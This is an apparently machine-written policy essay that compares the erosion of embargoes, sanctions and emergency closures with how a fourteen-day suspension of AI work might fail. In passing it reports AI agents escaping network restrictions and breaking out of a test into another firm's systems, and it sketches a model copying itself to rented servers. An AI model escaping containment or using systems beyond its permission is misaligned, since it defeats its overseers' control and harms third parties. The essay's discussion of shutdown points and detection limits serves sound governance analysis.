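# Whether the Erosion of Past Embargoes Predicts How Long a Short AI Emergency Suspension Would Hold

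## What an emergency suspension would stop and how it could fail

An emergency suspension of AI work is a crisis measure that stops a specified part of what AI developers do, such as training new models or offering finished ones to the public. It would last days or weeks. Most published proposals concern a long pause, an agreed stop of months or years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out limits on large-scale training and on research that would stay in force until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a five-year term with a withdrawal clause. Embargoes, the usual historical comparison, have also mostly eroded over months or years. Whether their history is a guide to a much shorter stop depends on what the stop covers and what it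 is for.

Suppose a developer in California finds copies of its newest model running on rented servers that nobody at the firm set up, and staff cannot tell how many copies exist. This could meet the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts: one or more general-purpose AI systems are no longer under anyone's control, and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The governments of the United States, China and several other countries ask every large developer to stop certain work for fourteen days. Whether they could legally order this is a separate matter, but they have to specify which work should stop.

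### Three things that could stop

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) divides a developer's computing among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer, all of which use the same chips. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a developer at full speed puts half its computing into capability research and 5 percent into safety research, leaving 45 percent for customers. The capability half covers both training runs and the developer's internal use of its best models to help build the next ones. A government might treat these two activities differently in a suspension, so they need to be considered separately.

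Training is the simplest to halt because the developer runs the job and can end it without customers noticing. After an agent escaped its network restrictions on 20 September 2026, OpenAI ended the training task within about three hours, according to *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (胡, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. If the developer rents its machines, the cloud operator could also cut them off.

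Internal use is harder to verify, since only the firm knows what its staff and models are doing. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that the company paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments. Development continued. A firm could call such a measure a suspension of internal use, though a rival could fairly object that work had carried on as usual under tighter security.

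Serving means running a finished model for its users, and running a copy takes far less computing than training the model did. A provider can withdraw a model that it hosts itself. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Worldwide access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. But withdrawing a model may not stop everything built on it. An AI agent consists of a model and an ordinary program that carries out the model's instructions, and the program often runs on another firm's server. If the model's output stops, the program still carries out the instructions already issued. Perez lists six places where someone could halt such a system, from the model to the power supply. They are controlled by model providers, the businesses that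 deploy agents, cloud operators, chip makers or regulators, and utilities or data centres. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) point out in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, preventing their use becomes very hard.

Safety research makes the boundary of a suspension hard to check. Gan assumes that safety research continues while capability research stops, which is sensible because investigators in the hypothetical case would need computing power to study the escaped model. But the machines would then stay on, and an outsider would have to judge what they were doing. From outside a data centre, a safety experiment may look much like a forbidden one.

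### Two purposes

The governments may want fourteen days in which nobody gains ground while experts assess the danger. A firm that stops alone could fall behind rivals that continue. If all of them stop, the gaps between them stay the same, and small breaches do limited harm because defection (doing the suspended work, or helping others do it, while the suspension is in force) takes time to produce an advantage.

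How much a defector could gain depends on catch-up time, the period it needs to reach the capability of a rival that has stopped. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a halted leader. It takes twelve months rather than six because 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas spreading from the leader, and that contribution fades as the gap closes. Fourteen days of cheating would cover about a twenty-sixth of the twelve months. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, catch-up time would fall to 4.4 months, still far longer than the suspension. These figures come from assumptions about a hypothetical race and are not estimates of any real country's position, but catch-up time would still exceed the suspension even if they were quite wrong.

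This argument is weaker for rivals who start level. A defector then has no gap to close and is ahead from the first day, so the risk depends on how long a lead must be to become decisive. Progress may also be uneven. Gan's scenario takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and it covers the second half of that distance in only about the last three months. Two secret weeks near the end would advance a defector much further than two at the beginning. The participants need a response window, the time in which they can still answer a discovered breach before it gives a decisive advantage, that is comfortably longer than the suspension. They could then respond in time even to a breach discovered after the fourteen days have ended.

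Halting new training does little to stop copies that are already running. Barnett and colleagues note that once a dangerous system exists, control has to focus on where it runs. Gruetzemacher argues that an out-of-control system must lose its ability to spread both globally and locally. It may survive in a contained state, but if the authorities lift the containment before they have neutralised it, the original problem returns. One data centre whose owner refuses to cooperate, or does not know what is on the machines, could be enough to keep the system going. A suspension that fails if even one relevant site keeps running is a weakest-link suspension.

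The difficulty of a weakest-link suspension depends heavily on how far the system has spread. Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown relatively straightforward technically if the system is only in data centres, but doubt that it is feasible once copies have spread widely across personal computers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that switching off the original system may not end the wider process, since other people and systems may already have acted on its outputs. The system's spread also changes who has to be involved. A few leading developers could agree not to gain on one another, but a search for running copies may involve every cloud operator with suitable hardware, including many that have never trained a model.

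An imperfect stop could still be enough for some runaway systems. Gruetzemacher separates accidents, in which AI systems interact too quickly for people to supervise them, from cases in which a system works against its operators. An accident may end once someone breaks the links between the systems, and for these cases Gruetzemacher favours circuit breakers, automatic halts designed for a quick restart, like those on stock exchanges. Each measure against a hostile system should stay in place until checks confirm that the threat is gone. A fixed term of fourteen days therefore suits an accident reasonably well, but it is close to arbitrary for a hostile system, because governments would have to extend the suspension on day fourteen or restart without knowing whether it was safe.

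### What counts as failure

People who say that a restriction "held for six years" or "collapsed at once" are often describing different events. The first breach is the first defection, whether or not anyone notices it. Material leakage is defection large enough to defeat the purpose of the restriction. Open abandonment is a participant's public withdrawal, or the formal lifting of the restriction under pressure. The detection lag is the time between a breach and others learning of it.

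Suppose that several firms begin a long pause in training with no end date, and that it goes as follows.

| Time from the start | What happens | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Day 9 | A team at one firm quietly restarts a small training job | First breach |
| Month 7 | An auditor finds the job in the firm's records | Detection, after a lag of about 200 days |
| Year 3 | Secret training yields a model well beyond the agreed limit | Material leakage |
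| Year 6 | One government announces that its firms will resume | Open abandonment |

This pause held for nine days if measured to the first breach, three years if measured to material leakage, and six years if measured to open abandonment. A historian working from public announcements would record six years. If the same firms had agreed to stop for only fourteen days, the small job on day nine would still have fallen inside the period, though nobody would have learned of it for months, and the later material leakage and open abandonment would never have occurred. That suspension would have succeeded if its aim was to keep anyone from gaining an advantage. But if the aim was to shut down a runaway system everywhere, and the job on day nine was running that system, it would have failed that day, because in a weakest-link suspension the first breach may already be material leakage.

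A participant can also leave openly without having cheated first, and the withdrawal clause in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* would make that exit lawful. The proposal includes the clause largely because a state outside the agreement might have a realistic chance of building frontier AI on its own.

The time it takes to detect an incident varies widely with who is looking. In OpenAI's September incident, by 胡's account, the company's monitors raised a top-level alert within 12 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Four days is more than a quarter of a fourteen-day suspension, and OpenAI was examining its own systems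 with no wish to hide anything from itself.

Outsiders would probably be slower to detect cheating. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect a government that breaks a training limit to do so covertly, perhaps by spreading one run over many sites with around 5,000 chips each. To enforce limits on the use of finished models, inspectors would have to know of every running copy. In Gan's model, monitoring just strong enough to deter cheating at the start of a long pause would take about 31 months, on average, to find a secret programme. At that rate, the chance of finding one within fourteen days is about 1.5 percent. A short suspension would therefore have to rely on something other than the fear of being caught in time, such as physically cutting off machines or a shared fear of the runaway system.

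Comparing long and short restrictions requires the concept of hazard, which is the chance that a restriction fails in the next unit of time, given that it has held so far. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to a chance of failure of about 11 percent over a year. Suppose that a certain kind of restriction has an even chance of surviving for three years. If its hazard is constant, the chance of failure in the first fourteen days is just under 1 percent. But that chance could also be one in five if the hazard is high at first, when nobody is prepared and the rules are unclear, and much lower afterward. A record that gives only the typical lifetime is therefore not enough to estimate the risk in the first fourteen days. The hazard also depends on the kind of failure, since the hazard of a first breach may be high in the same week that the hazard of open abandonment is close to zero.

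### Denying goods to others and holding back oneself

The target of an embargo never agreed to it, still wants the goods and will often pay above the normal price, so any trader willing to take the risk can earn the difference. Leakage needs a seller, a route and a means of payment, which take time to arrange but can then be reused.

In a suspension, the producers restrain themselves. A developer that defects already has the chips, staff and model, so an engineer could restart a paused job within an hour. The developer doesn't face the physical obstacles that slow the first leak in an embargo, such as finding a smuggler and getting goods across a border.

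The motives also differ, since a trader breaks an embargo for money, while a developer breaks a suspension to gain ground on rivals that have stopped or because it suspects they haven't. Gan's model fairly describes this temptation by assuming that each side prefers mutual restraint to a race but would most like to advance in secret. But the developers in the invented case share a danger. If they believe the warning, they have their own reasons to want the suspension to work, which the target of an embargo seldom has.

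Real measures can mix the two forms. The US directive of June 2026 began by denying goods to foreigners, but within Anthropic it became a producer's withdrawal of its own product. The reverse could also happen. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that computing providers can suspend access to hardware in an emergency. If one developer refused to stop, a government might ask its cloud operator to do this, which would place an embargo on a single customer within a suspension that everyone else had joined voluntarily.

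These differences bias the comparison in opposite directions. The target of an embargo can spend years finding substitutes and building smuggling routes, and fourteen days leave little time for either, so the history of embargoes may make a short suspension look more fragile than it is. But a developer could defect from the first hour, which few embargo-breakers can do, so the same history may also make a suspension look more secure than it is. It is unclear whether a record measured in years can help predict what would happen over a few days.

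## How long embargoes held and when they first leaked

Economists nearly always record the length of sanctions in whole years. The largest collection is the Global Sanctions Data Base, whose fourth release covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. A case begins with an official decision, such as an executive order or a UN resolution, and ends when the country or organisation that imposed the sanction lifts it. *From Imposition to Lifting* (Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues, 2026) puts the average duration in this collection at about 5.5 years. GIGA (2019), a German research institute that counted more than 290 sanctions, found that US sanctions lasted eight years on average, UN sanctions seven, European Union sanctions six, and those of regional bodies such as the African Union five.

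Few of these cases resemble an embargo on a vital good. About 80 percent of the sanctions in force between pairs of countries in 2023 restricted travel, finance, arms or military aid rather than trade, according to Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*. Complete bans on trade have affected fewer than one country pair in a thousand since 2003. Financial and travel sanctions may last longer because they cost the sender little.

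Many sanctions end quickly, but a few last for decades. Felbermayr and colleagues report that sanctions from the 1950s that have since ended lasted more than 13 years on average, and those from the 2010s only 2.7 years. Part of that fall is an artefact, because the average excludes sanctions that are still in force. A sanction can also remain formally in force for a long time with little effect. The EU's arms embargo on China dates from 1989 and was still officially in force when GIGA wrote, with practically no effect on European arms sales.

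Sanctions also don't necessarily end because they eroded. *On the Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Caetano, Galego and Caleiro, 2023) covers 539 sanctions that began between 1994 and 2018, of which 362 had ended by 2018. It attributes 76 percent of the endings to the target's compliance and the rest to the sender giving up. GIGA, by contrast, finds that fewer than half of all sanctions end after meaningful concessions. Caetano and colleagues count partial successes and negotiated settlements as compliance, which probably explains some of the gap. By either estimate, many of the short-lived sanctions in these collections worked.

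### How much trade a ban stops

Kwon and colleagues also measured trade during and after a ban. They compared 795 pairs of countries for which a complete trade ban began and ended before 2019 with more than 46,000 pairs that never had one. Their baseline is a gravity model, economists' standard method for predicting trade between two countries from their size and the distance between them. Older studies usually estimated one common effect for all bans. This study sorted the pairs into 37 groups by the years in which the ban began and ended, then estimated a separate effect for each group in each year.

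On average, a complete ban removed an estimated 58 percent of the trade between sender and target. The older method gave 38 percent on the same data. The standard error of the new estimate implies a range of about 19 to 78 percent, and even at the top of that range, about a fifth of the trade would have continued. Kwon and colleagues suggest that some governments obtained waivers and others did not fully enforce the rules.

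The effect seems to grow stronger after five years, which is odd if embargoes erode. This is probably because the study counts only direct trade between sender and target, and misses goods that travel through a third country or go to a new buyer. A ban can therefore reduce direct trade further over time while constraining the target less. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) reports that in the year after the EU embargo and the G7 price cap of December 2022, Russia's seaborne crude exports to the countries behind those measures fell by about 91 percent, while its total exports hardly changed.

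Once governments lift a ban, trade on average returns to near its earlier level within roughly a year. According to the Bundesbank's *How trade sanctions affect bilateral trade while they are in force*, trade recovers fully after bans of up to six years but tends to stay lower after longer ones. Traders evidently keep their contacts through a stop of several years, so a two-week stop would leave almost all of the old arrangements ready for use, making it as easy to cheat during the stop as to resume lawful work afterwards.

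This evidence shows almost nothing about the first weeks of a ban. If a ban begins in November, the annual trade figures for its first year include ten months of ordinary trade, and Kwon and colleagues warn that late starts may make the initial effect look too small. Of their 3,550 yearly observations under sanctions, only 76 come from bans that lasted a single year, while 1,397 come from one group of countries under a 14-year ban. *Bystander on the Fence* (2026), a study of the sanctions on Russia, leaves out 2022, partly because annual data cannot separate the months before the measures from the months after.

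### Four restrictions and their dates

Governments announce when they lift a restriction, but the first breach is harder to date because smugglers keep it secret. The earliest documented leak gives only the latest possible date for that breach. Four restrictions with reasonably clear dates show how far apart the first documented leak and the official end can be.

| Restriction | Start | First documented leak | Material leakage or abandonment |
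|---|---|---|---|
| British oil embargo on Rhodesia | 17 December 1965 | Early 1966: petrol arrives by road from South Africa | During 1966: supplies cover rationed demand. Formal end in December 1979 |
| UN embargo on Iraq | 6 August 1990 | By December 1990: small-scale smuggling over land borders | 2000: Iraq pumps oil to Syria outside UN control. Formal end in May 2003 |
| British travel ban over the Omicron variant of Covid-19 | 26 November 2021 | Before the ban: Dutch samples from 19 November contain the variant | 6 December: minister confirms spread within England. Formal end on 15 December |
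| US controls on AI chips for China | 7 October 2022 | March 2023: reports of Chinese firms renting access to banned chips | 2024–25: trade records point to billions of dollars in smuggled servers. Still in force |

The Rhodesian embargo formally lasted fourteen years but leaked within about two months. Rhodesia's neighbours never intended to take part, and the roads for trading with it already existed. The embargo on Iraq was much tighter. Governments agreed on it and put it into effect within four days, according to CEPR, a network of economists, and even Switzerland joined. In December 1990, four months into the embargo, CIA director William Webster told Congress that it had shut off 97 percent of Iraq's exports and more than 90 percent of its imports, and that smuggling was tiny by comparison. Four months is eight times as long as a fourteen-day suspension. If participants in a suspension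 only wanted to keep rivals from gaining ground, a result like that would be more than enough.

It would not be good enough for a weakest-link suspension, for which the Omicron ban is the better comparison, although it restricted travellers and not goods. Britain closed its border to most visitors from six southern African countries two days after South Africa reported the variant, about as fast as governments act. But the variant had already reached Europe, so the ban could at best slow its arrival. Ministers dropped the ban after nineteen days because the variant was spreading at home. Copies of an escaped AI system could likewise be on other machines before anyone orders a stop. In that case the first breach would predate the suspension, and the risk of later defection would be irrelevant.

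An unbroken restriction may also be a poor guide to how long an AI suspension would hold. CEPR suggests that the most faithfully observed sanction in history may be Canada's withdrawal of landing rights from South African aircraft during apartheid. No South African aircraft landed in Canada afterwards, but none had landed there before either. A developer with no training run planned for the next fortnight could comply with a suspension just as easily, and its compliance would be little evidence of what it would do if stopping disrupted its plans.

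### The American chip controls

Of the four embargoes, only the controls on AI chips target AI development itself. They began as a ban on selling China chips that exceeded set limits on computing speed and on the speed of data transfer between chips. By early November 2022, a month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its banned A100 with slower links between chips. Nvidia could start early because the government had warned it in August that A100 exports would need a licence. The A800 was legal, so it would not appear in a record of violations, but it gave Chinese developers much of what the rule was meant to deny them.

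Smuggling developed more slowly. By June 2023 reporters had found banned chips on sale in Shenzhen, but only in small numbers and at high prices, and the large flows came later. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, whereas Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Classification errors could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces restricted chips through university purchases, transshipment in Southeast Asia and the ownership structure of an importer that had bought $4.6 billion of hardware. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* describes a route that crosses no border, since at least two Nvidia customers in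 California have Chinese owners.

Renting chips avoids the need to move them. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, the output of a large nuclear reactor. Leakage was therefore material by 2026. The controls may still have slowed Chinese developers, because none of these estimates shows how much computing China would have had without the controls.

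American officials took far longer to close each gap than firms took to open it. Rules covering the A800 took effect on 17 November 2023 (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*), about a year after the chip was first offered. The delay for rented computing was more than three and a half years. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes these rules, issued guidance about chips bound for the foreign units of Chinese firms. Exporters needed a licence for these chips, but BIS (2026) did not require data centres operating in good faith to stop using chips they already had.

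BIS (2026) did not announce a rule on rented access until 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (a chip's speed combined with the precision of its arithmetic), or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that chips sent there will go on to China.

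Even this rule allows grace periods longer than a fourteen-day suspension. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and some shipments on their way when the rule took effect have 30 days to arrive. The rule also restricts the supply of chips, whereas a suspension must stop the use of chips already installed. Officials would have no time during a suspension to find a loophole, draft an amendment and enforce it, so any gap in the original text like the one that allowed the A800 would probably stay open until the suspension ended.

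### From 5.5 years to fourteen days

If a suspension failed at the same constant rate at which sanctions end, its chance of failing within two weeks could be calculated from the average duration of a sanction. An average of 5.5 years gives a hazard of 1/5.5, or about 0.18 per year. The chance that a restriction ends within *t* years is then 1 − e^(−*t*/5.5), which is about 0.7 percent for fourteen days (0.038 years). Other averages also give low chances. The eight-year average for American sanctions gives 0.5 percent, and the 2.7-year average for completed sanctions from the 2010s gives 1.4 percent.

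A constant hazard fits the data on sanctions well at six years, but that fit is almost worthless as evidence about the first fortnight. Caetano and colleagues report that sanctions last 4.75 years on average and that 70 percent last less than six. A constant hazard with that average predicts 72 percent. Suppose instead that 5 percent of sanctions collapsed within two weeks and the rest followed the same constant hazard. The share ending within six years would rise only from 72 to 73 percent, and the average would fall by about three months. The chance of failure within fourteen days would rise from 0.8 percent to nearly 6 percent, but nobody could notice the difference in records that count whole years.

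Caetano and colleagues estimated the hazard separately for different periods after the start and found that it appears to fall over time, although the differences between many of the periods are too small to be reliable. Even if the first-year hazard were three times the average, the chance of an ending within fourteen days would be only about 2 percent. Many early endings also favor the sender. GIGA notes that targets that expect to lose tend to concede quickly, and that the African Union's sanctions after coups usually end once the parties agree on a return to civilian rule.

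More seriously, the 0.7 percent figure measures formal lifting, which is the wrong event. It is probably too high as an estimate of open abandonment for an ordinary sanction. Only about a quarter of the endings that Caetano and colleagues studied came from the sender giving up, which would reduce the figure to less than 0.2 percent. GIGA's stricter view of success would put it nearer 0.4 percent. But a suspension whose purpose has already failed can be abandoned quickly, as the Omicron ban was after nineteen days.

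The same 0.7 percent is far too low as an estimate of the chance of a first breach. In one of the four cases above, the first documented leak came before the restriction began, and in the other three it came within about two, four and five months. The median is about three months. If a restriction has an even chance of leaking within three months, and the risk is constant over time, the chance of a leak in the first fourteen days is about 10 percent. Four well-known cases are a very small sample, and people chose to study them partly because they leaked. But the dates record when someone documented a leak, and the first breach may have come much earlier. The 10 percent is useful mainly because it shows that the same method gives a risk more than ten times as large when applied to first leaks.

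Material leakage within two weeks is harder to find. Rhodesia needed some months to cover its rationed demand, chip smuggling reached billions of dollars only in the second and third years of the controls, and Iraq waited a decade for its pipeline to Syria. This record is encouraging for a suspension that only has to keep rivals level, because material leakage is what would defeat it. The main reservation is that a defecting AI developer, unlike these targets, would not need to smuggle anything in.

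### Which causes of erosion are fast enough

Sanctions leak for several reasons, at very different speeds. The fastest is a route through a third country that is already open, such as the road from South Africa to Rhodesia. Russia took a little longer to find new buyers for its oil. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026), which estimates trade from satellite images of ports, compared February to November 2022 with the period after the EU embargo took effect that December. The shift away from western ports was already in place by December, whereas a shift caused by the embargo should have grown once the ban was in force. Trade records also show crude moving to India and China from the spring and summer. Buyers had notice too, because the EU agreed on the embargo six months before it applied.

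*Bystander on the Fence* is more cautious about the same year and counts the inability to switch between oil suppliers among its short-run effects. The two accounts are compatible if the first cargoes moved within months but full replacement took about a year. Felbermayr and colleagues cite figures showing that China and India together bought close to 75 percent of Russia's crude exports by the first quarter of 2023, up from 26 percent in 2021. The speed of redirection also depends on the good. *Economic Power in International Trade* ranks crude oil as the easiest to redirect and specialised machinery as the hardest, though it has no direct estimate for machinery.

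AI computing belongs at both ends of that ranking. New supplies of advanced chips, like those of other specialised equipment, are hard to arrange. Rented computing is more like oil, since a developer can run the same job on suitable machines in another country. A firm with an account and data already at a foreign site could probably move a job there within days, but a firm that had to set up a company like Megaspeed could not do so in two weeks. Existing third-country routes are therefore the most likely of the familiar causes to matter in a short suspension, unless the countries that host the machines join it from the start.

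Nvidia needed about ten weeks from the government's warning to offer a substitute chip, the A800, which was quick for hardware. In a suspension, the equivalent could be a training run cut to just below the size limit, or capability research labeled as safety research. Neither needs a new product, and an engineer could arrange either on the first day. Whether this counts as defection depends on how the order defines the suspended work. Customers who lose access to an AI service can also switch to substitutes, but that does not by itself restart the work a suspension is meant to stop.

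Lost sales begin at once, but they take months to change policy. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Morrison Foerster recounts that the new administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and American allies. The rule lasted about four months, and a change of president helped to end it. The ban on selling better chips to China held longer. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that BIS replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, more than three years after the first controls. Caetano and colleagues find that senders are more likely to give up on trade and travel sanctions than on military ones, which fits the idea that cost to the sender matters. Two weeks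 of lost revenue would bring complaints and requests for exemptions. These might persuade a government not to renew a suspension, but would be unlikely to end one early unless it also covered serving models.

The target itself adapts even more slowly. Felbermayr and colleagues cite an estimate that trade sanctions raised Iran's output in some agricultural sectors by up to 30 percent as farmers replaced imports. Such changes take seasons or years, and no country could build a chip industry in two weeks. But long negotiations over a sanction give its target time to build reserves or change what it produces before it starts, as CEPR observes of the EU's sanctions on the former Yugoslavia. If developers knew a week in advance that a suspension was coming, they could bring forward a large training run, copy a model to machines the suspension wouldn't cover, or reserve computing abroad. In this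 one respect, the history of embargoes supports a short, sudden measure over a carefully negotiated one.

Political fatigue usually takes years to set in. Barack Obama lifted sanctions on 44 countries in 2009, more than six years after George W. Bush's administration had imposed them, and GIGA attributes many such decisions to new governments reassessing the costs and benefits. Enforcement can weaken well before that. *Understanding and improving sanctions today* (Sabatini and Isard, 2025) reports that the United States stopped updating its enforcement against third parties that trade with Russia in January 2025, not quite three years after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Fatigue could hardly set in during a single fourteen-day suspension, but it could if governments kept renewing one. Eight renewals would extend the suspension to eighteen weeks, slightly longer than the AI Diffusion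 Rule lasted.

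## Emergency closures of airspace and stock exchanges

Emergency closures are a better guide to the first two weeks of a restriction than annual sanctions records, because witnesses recorded their timing to the day, and sometimes to the minute. The four closures below lasted from two days to twenty months. They are not a fair sample, since authorities seldom order a closure they expect people to ignore.

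| Closure | Who ordered it | Who had to comply | Time to take effect | First evasion or open pressure | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airspace, 11 September 2001 | US Transportation Secretary | All civil aircraft, over 4,500 of them in the air | Under three hours | 13 September: business flyers protest | New security checks; airlines resume on 13 September |
| European airspace, 15 April 2010 | National aviation authorities | All airlines in the affected areas | Within two days of the eruption | 17 April: airlines run test flights | Ash limits replace the ban on 20 April |
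| Boeing 737 MAX, 11 March 2019 | National regulators, one by one | 59 airlines with 387 aircraft | Three days for most of the world | 12 March: the US regulator declines to join | Redesign; US approval on 18 November 2020 |
| New York Stock Exchange, 31 July 1914 | The exchange's Governing Committee | About 1,100 members, and many outsiders who had a choice | Minutes | 1 August: report of a private bond offer | Financial recovery; full reopening on 15 December |

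### Grounding aircraft

The United States closed its airspace in steps on 11 September 2001. According to a chronology by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2022), which regulates US flying and runs air traffic control, the first step came at 9:04 a.m., when Boston's control centre stopped departures. The second hijacked airliner had hit the World Trade Center about a minute earlier. The FAA banned takeoffs towards New York from the surrounding regions at 9:06 and from the whole country at 9:08. The trade publication AIN (2007) reports that the FAA banned all departures at 9:26 and ordered every aircraft to land at 9:45. Official counts of the aircraft then in the air range from about 4,300 to 4,873. *Shutting Down the Sky*, a US National Archives article (Dwyre, 2021), reports that the sky was clear of commercial and private flights by 12:16 p.m.

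Nobody had planned for the shutdown of US airspace on September 11, 2001, but the FAA could reach nearly everyone it needed to. AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was 'Organized Mayhem'* (2001) reports that 17,500 FAA controllers directed the landings. Canada closed its airspace within an hour and took in 120 flights from overseas. Airlines also had little reason to resist, since the attacks frightened them too and no competitor could gain by continuing to fly.

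Airlines could resume on 13 September at 11 a.m., about fifty hours after the stop began, but only from airports that had certified new security measures. The list of approved airports grew from 52 to at least 200 within three hours (AIN, 2007). Private and business aircraft were to return at the same time, but the Transportation Secretary reversed that decision because of FBI and CIA concerns. The business flyers' association then asked its members to protest by letter and telephone. The first open pressure therefore came from people who were still grounded after others had resumed flying. If a suspension of AI work ended for some developers before others, those still suspended could complain in the same way.

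Airlines challenged the European airspace closure of 2010 while it was still in full force, because nobody had established how much volcanic ash an aircraft could safely fly through. Under the existing rule, pilots had to avoid ash altogether, so when the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull sent ash over northern Europe, authorities had little choice but to close the airspace. The University of Reading (2013) counts 100,000 cancelled flights and cites an industry estimate that airlines lost £130 million a day. On 17 April, two days into the closure, KLM and Lufthansa flew aircraft without passengers to test the air, and British Airways did the same a day later. The airlines had permission for these flights and reported no damage.

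On 20 April, Britain's regulator stopped requiring aircraft to avoid all ash and set a limit on ash concentration instead. Parallel Parliament's *Volcanic Ash (Impact on Aviation) Debate* (2010) records a minister's explanation that the regulator had reviewed data from test flights and engine manufacturers had worked out what their engines could tolerate. Regulators later raised the limit to as much as 4 milligrams per cubic metre, according to *Volcanic ash to fly or not to fly*, a report by the engineering institution IMechE. The volcano was still erupting when flights resumed. The authorities abandoned the original rule after five days because the airlines and manufacturers had given them grounds for a different one.

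The dispute over the evidence for grounding the Boeing 737 MAX came at the start. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, less than five months after a Lion Air crash of the same model. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, and Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. That day the FAA said its review showed no basis for a grounding. It changed its position on 13 March, after satellite data and evidence from the crash site pointed to similarities between the two accidents. The regulator in the manufacturer's own country was thus among the last to act, and American airlines could lawfully fly the aircraft for two days after China grounded it.

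No airline is known to have carried passengers on a MAX against its own regulator's orders during the twenty months of the American grounding. The losses were large, but airlines could fly other models and seek compensation from Boeing. They also had no equivalent of the ash test flights, because an uneventful trip proved little about a fault that had appeared in only two of many thousands of flights. The grounding therefore had to last until the plane was redesigned.

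Airlines complied less with a milder American order. During the government shutdown of 2025, the FAA (2025) ordered cuts of up to 10 percent in flights at major airports from 7 November, to relieve short-staffed control centres. The order lasted ten days. Deseret News (2025) reported that many airlines ignored it and cancelled fewer flights than normal, and that the FAA was considering fines. Flights were easy to observe, but the order did not forbid any particular departure, and the staffing problem was already easing. A suspension that required developers to cut their computing by a tenth could fail in the same way, whereas under a complete stop any single job would be a violation.

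A stop of only hours can cause disruption for days. Lichtenberg's *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages at banks* (2026) describes a network failure on 13 November 2026 that disrupted radar and radio at 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centres. The FAA halted departures for more than four hours. Associated Press' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to dig out* (2026) reports more than 2,500 cancellations the next day, and Cartwright's *FAA Ground Stop* (2026) reports that airlines cancelled another 1,458 flights on Sunday because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places.

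### The closed exchange and the street outside

In the last days of July 1914, war in Europe closed one stock exchange after another, until New York was the only large market where investors could still sell. *The New York Stock Exchange in the Crisis of 1914* (Noble, 1915), written by the exchange's president, describes what followed. On the morning of 31 July, 36 of the 42 members of the Governing Committee met as orders to sell at ruinous prices piled up. They voted by a large majority to close, finishing four minutes before trading was due to start at ten. The employee who rang the opening gong had been told to wait for the president's word.

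Noble insists that the exchange closed itself without pressure from anyone. The economist Silber (2003) disagrees in *What Happened to Liquidity When World War I Shut the NYSE?*, noting that at 9:30 the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. had relayed a message from Treasury Secretary William McAdoo suggesting closure. But the members needed little persuading, because many expected to go bankrupt if the market opened. Brokers on the floor cheered the closure announcement.

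The vote bound only the exchange's members, so shares could still change hands through other exchanges, auctioneers, bond dealers and the Curb, an outdoor market for unlisted shares. Most of these stopped trading too. Nearly all the regional exchanges closed the same day, and no auction room in the country sold securities until the worst had passed.

Evasion began almost at once. In a letter dated 1 August, one day after the closure, the Baltimore exchange complained that a New York member firm had offered bonds to a local trust company at a large discount. On 3 August a newspaper advertisement signed "New York Curb" offered an "emergency stock market" in all classes of securities, though the Curb's chairman repudiated it the next day. The rules were also unclear. On 3 August the committee of five that ran the exchange during the closure advised members to make any absolutely necessary trades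 quietly and keep the prices out of print. Later it ruled that members "may" send their orders to the exchange's clearing house. Some concluded that they could trade elsewhere too, and within days the committee had to change the word to "must".

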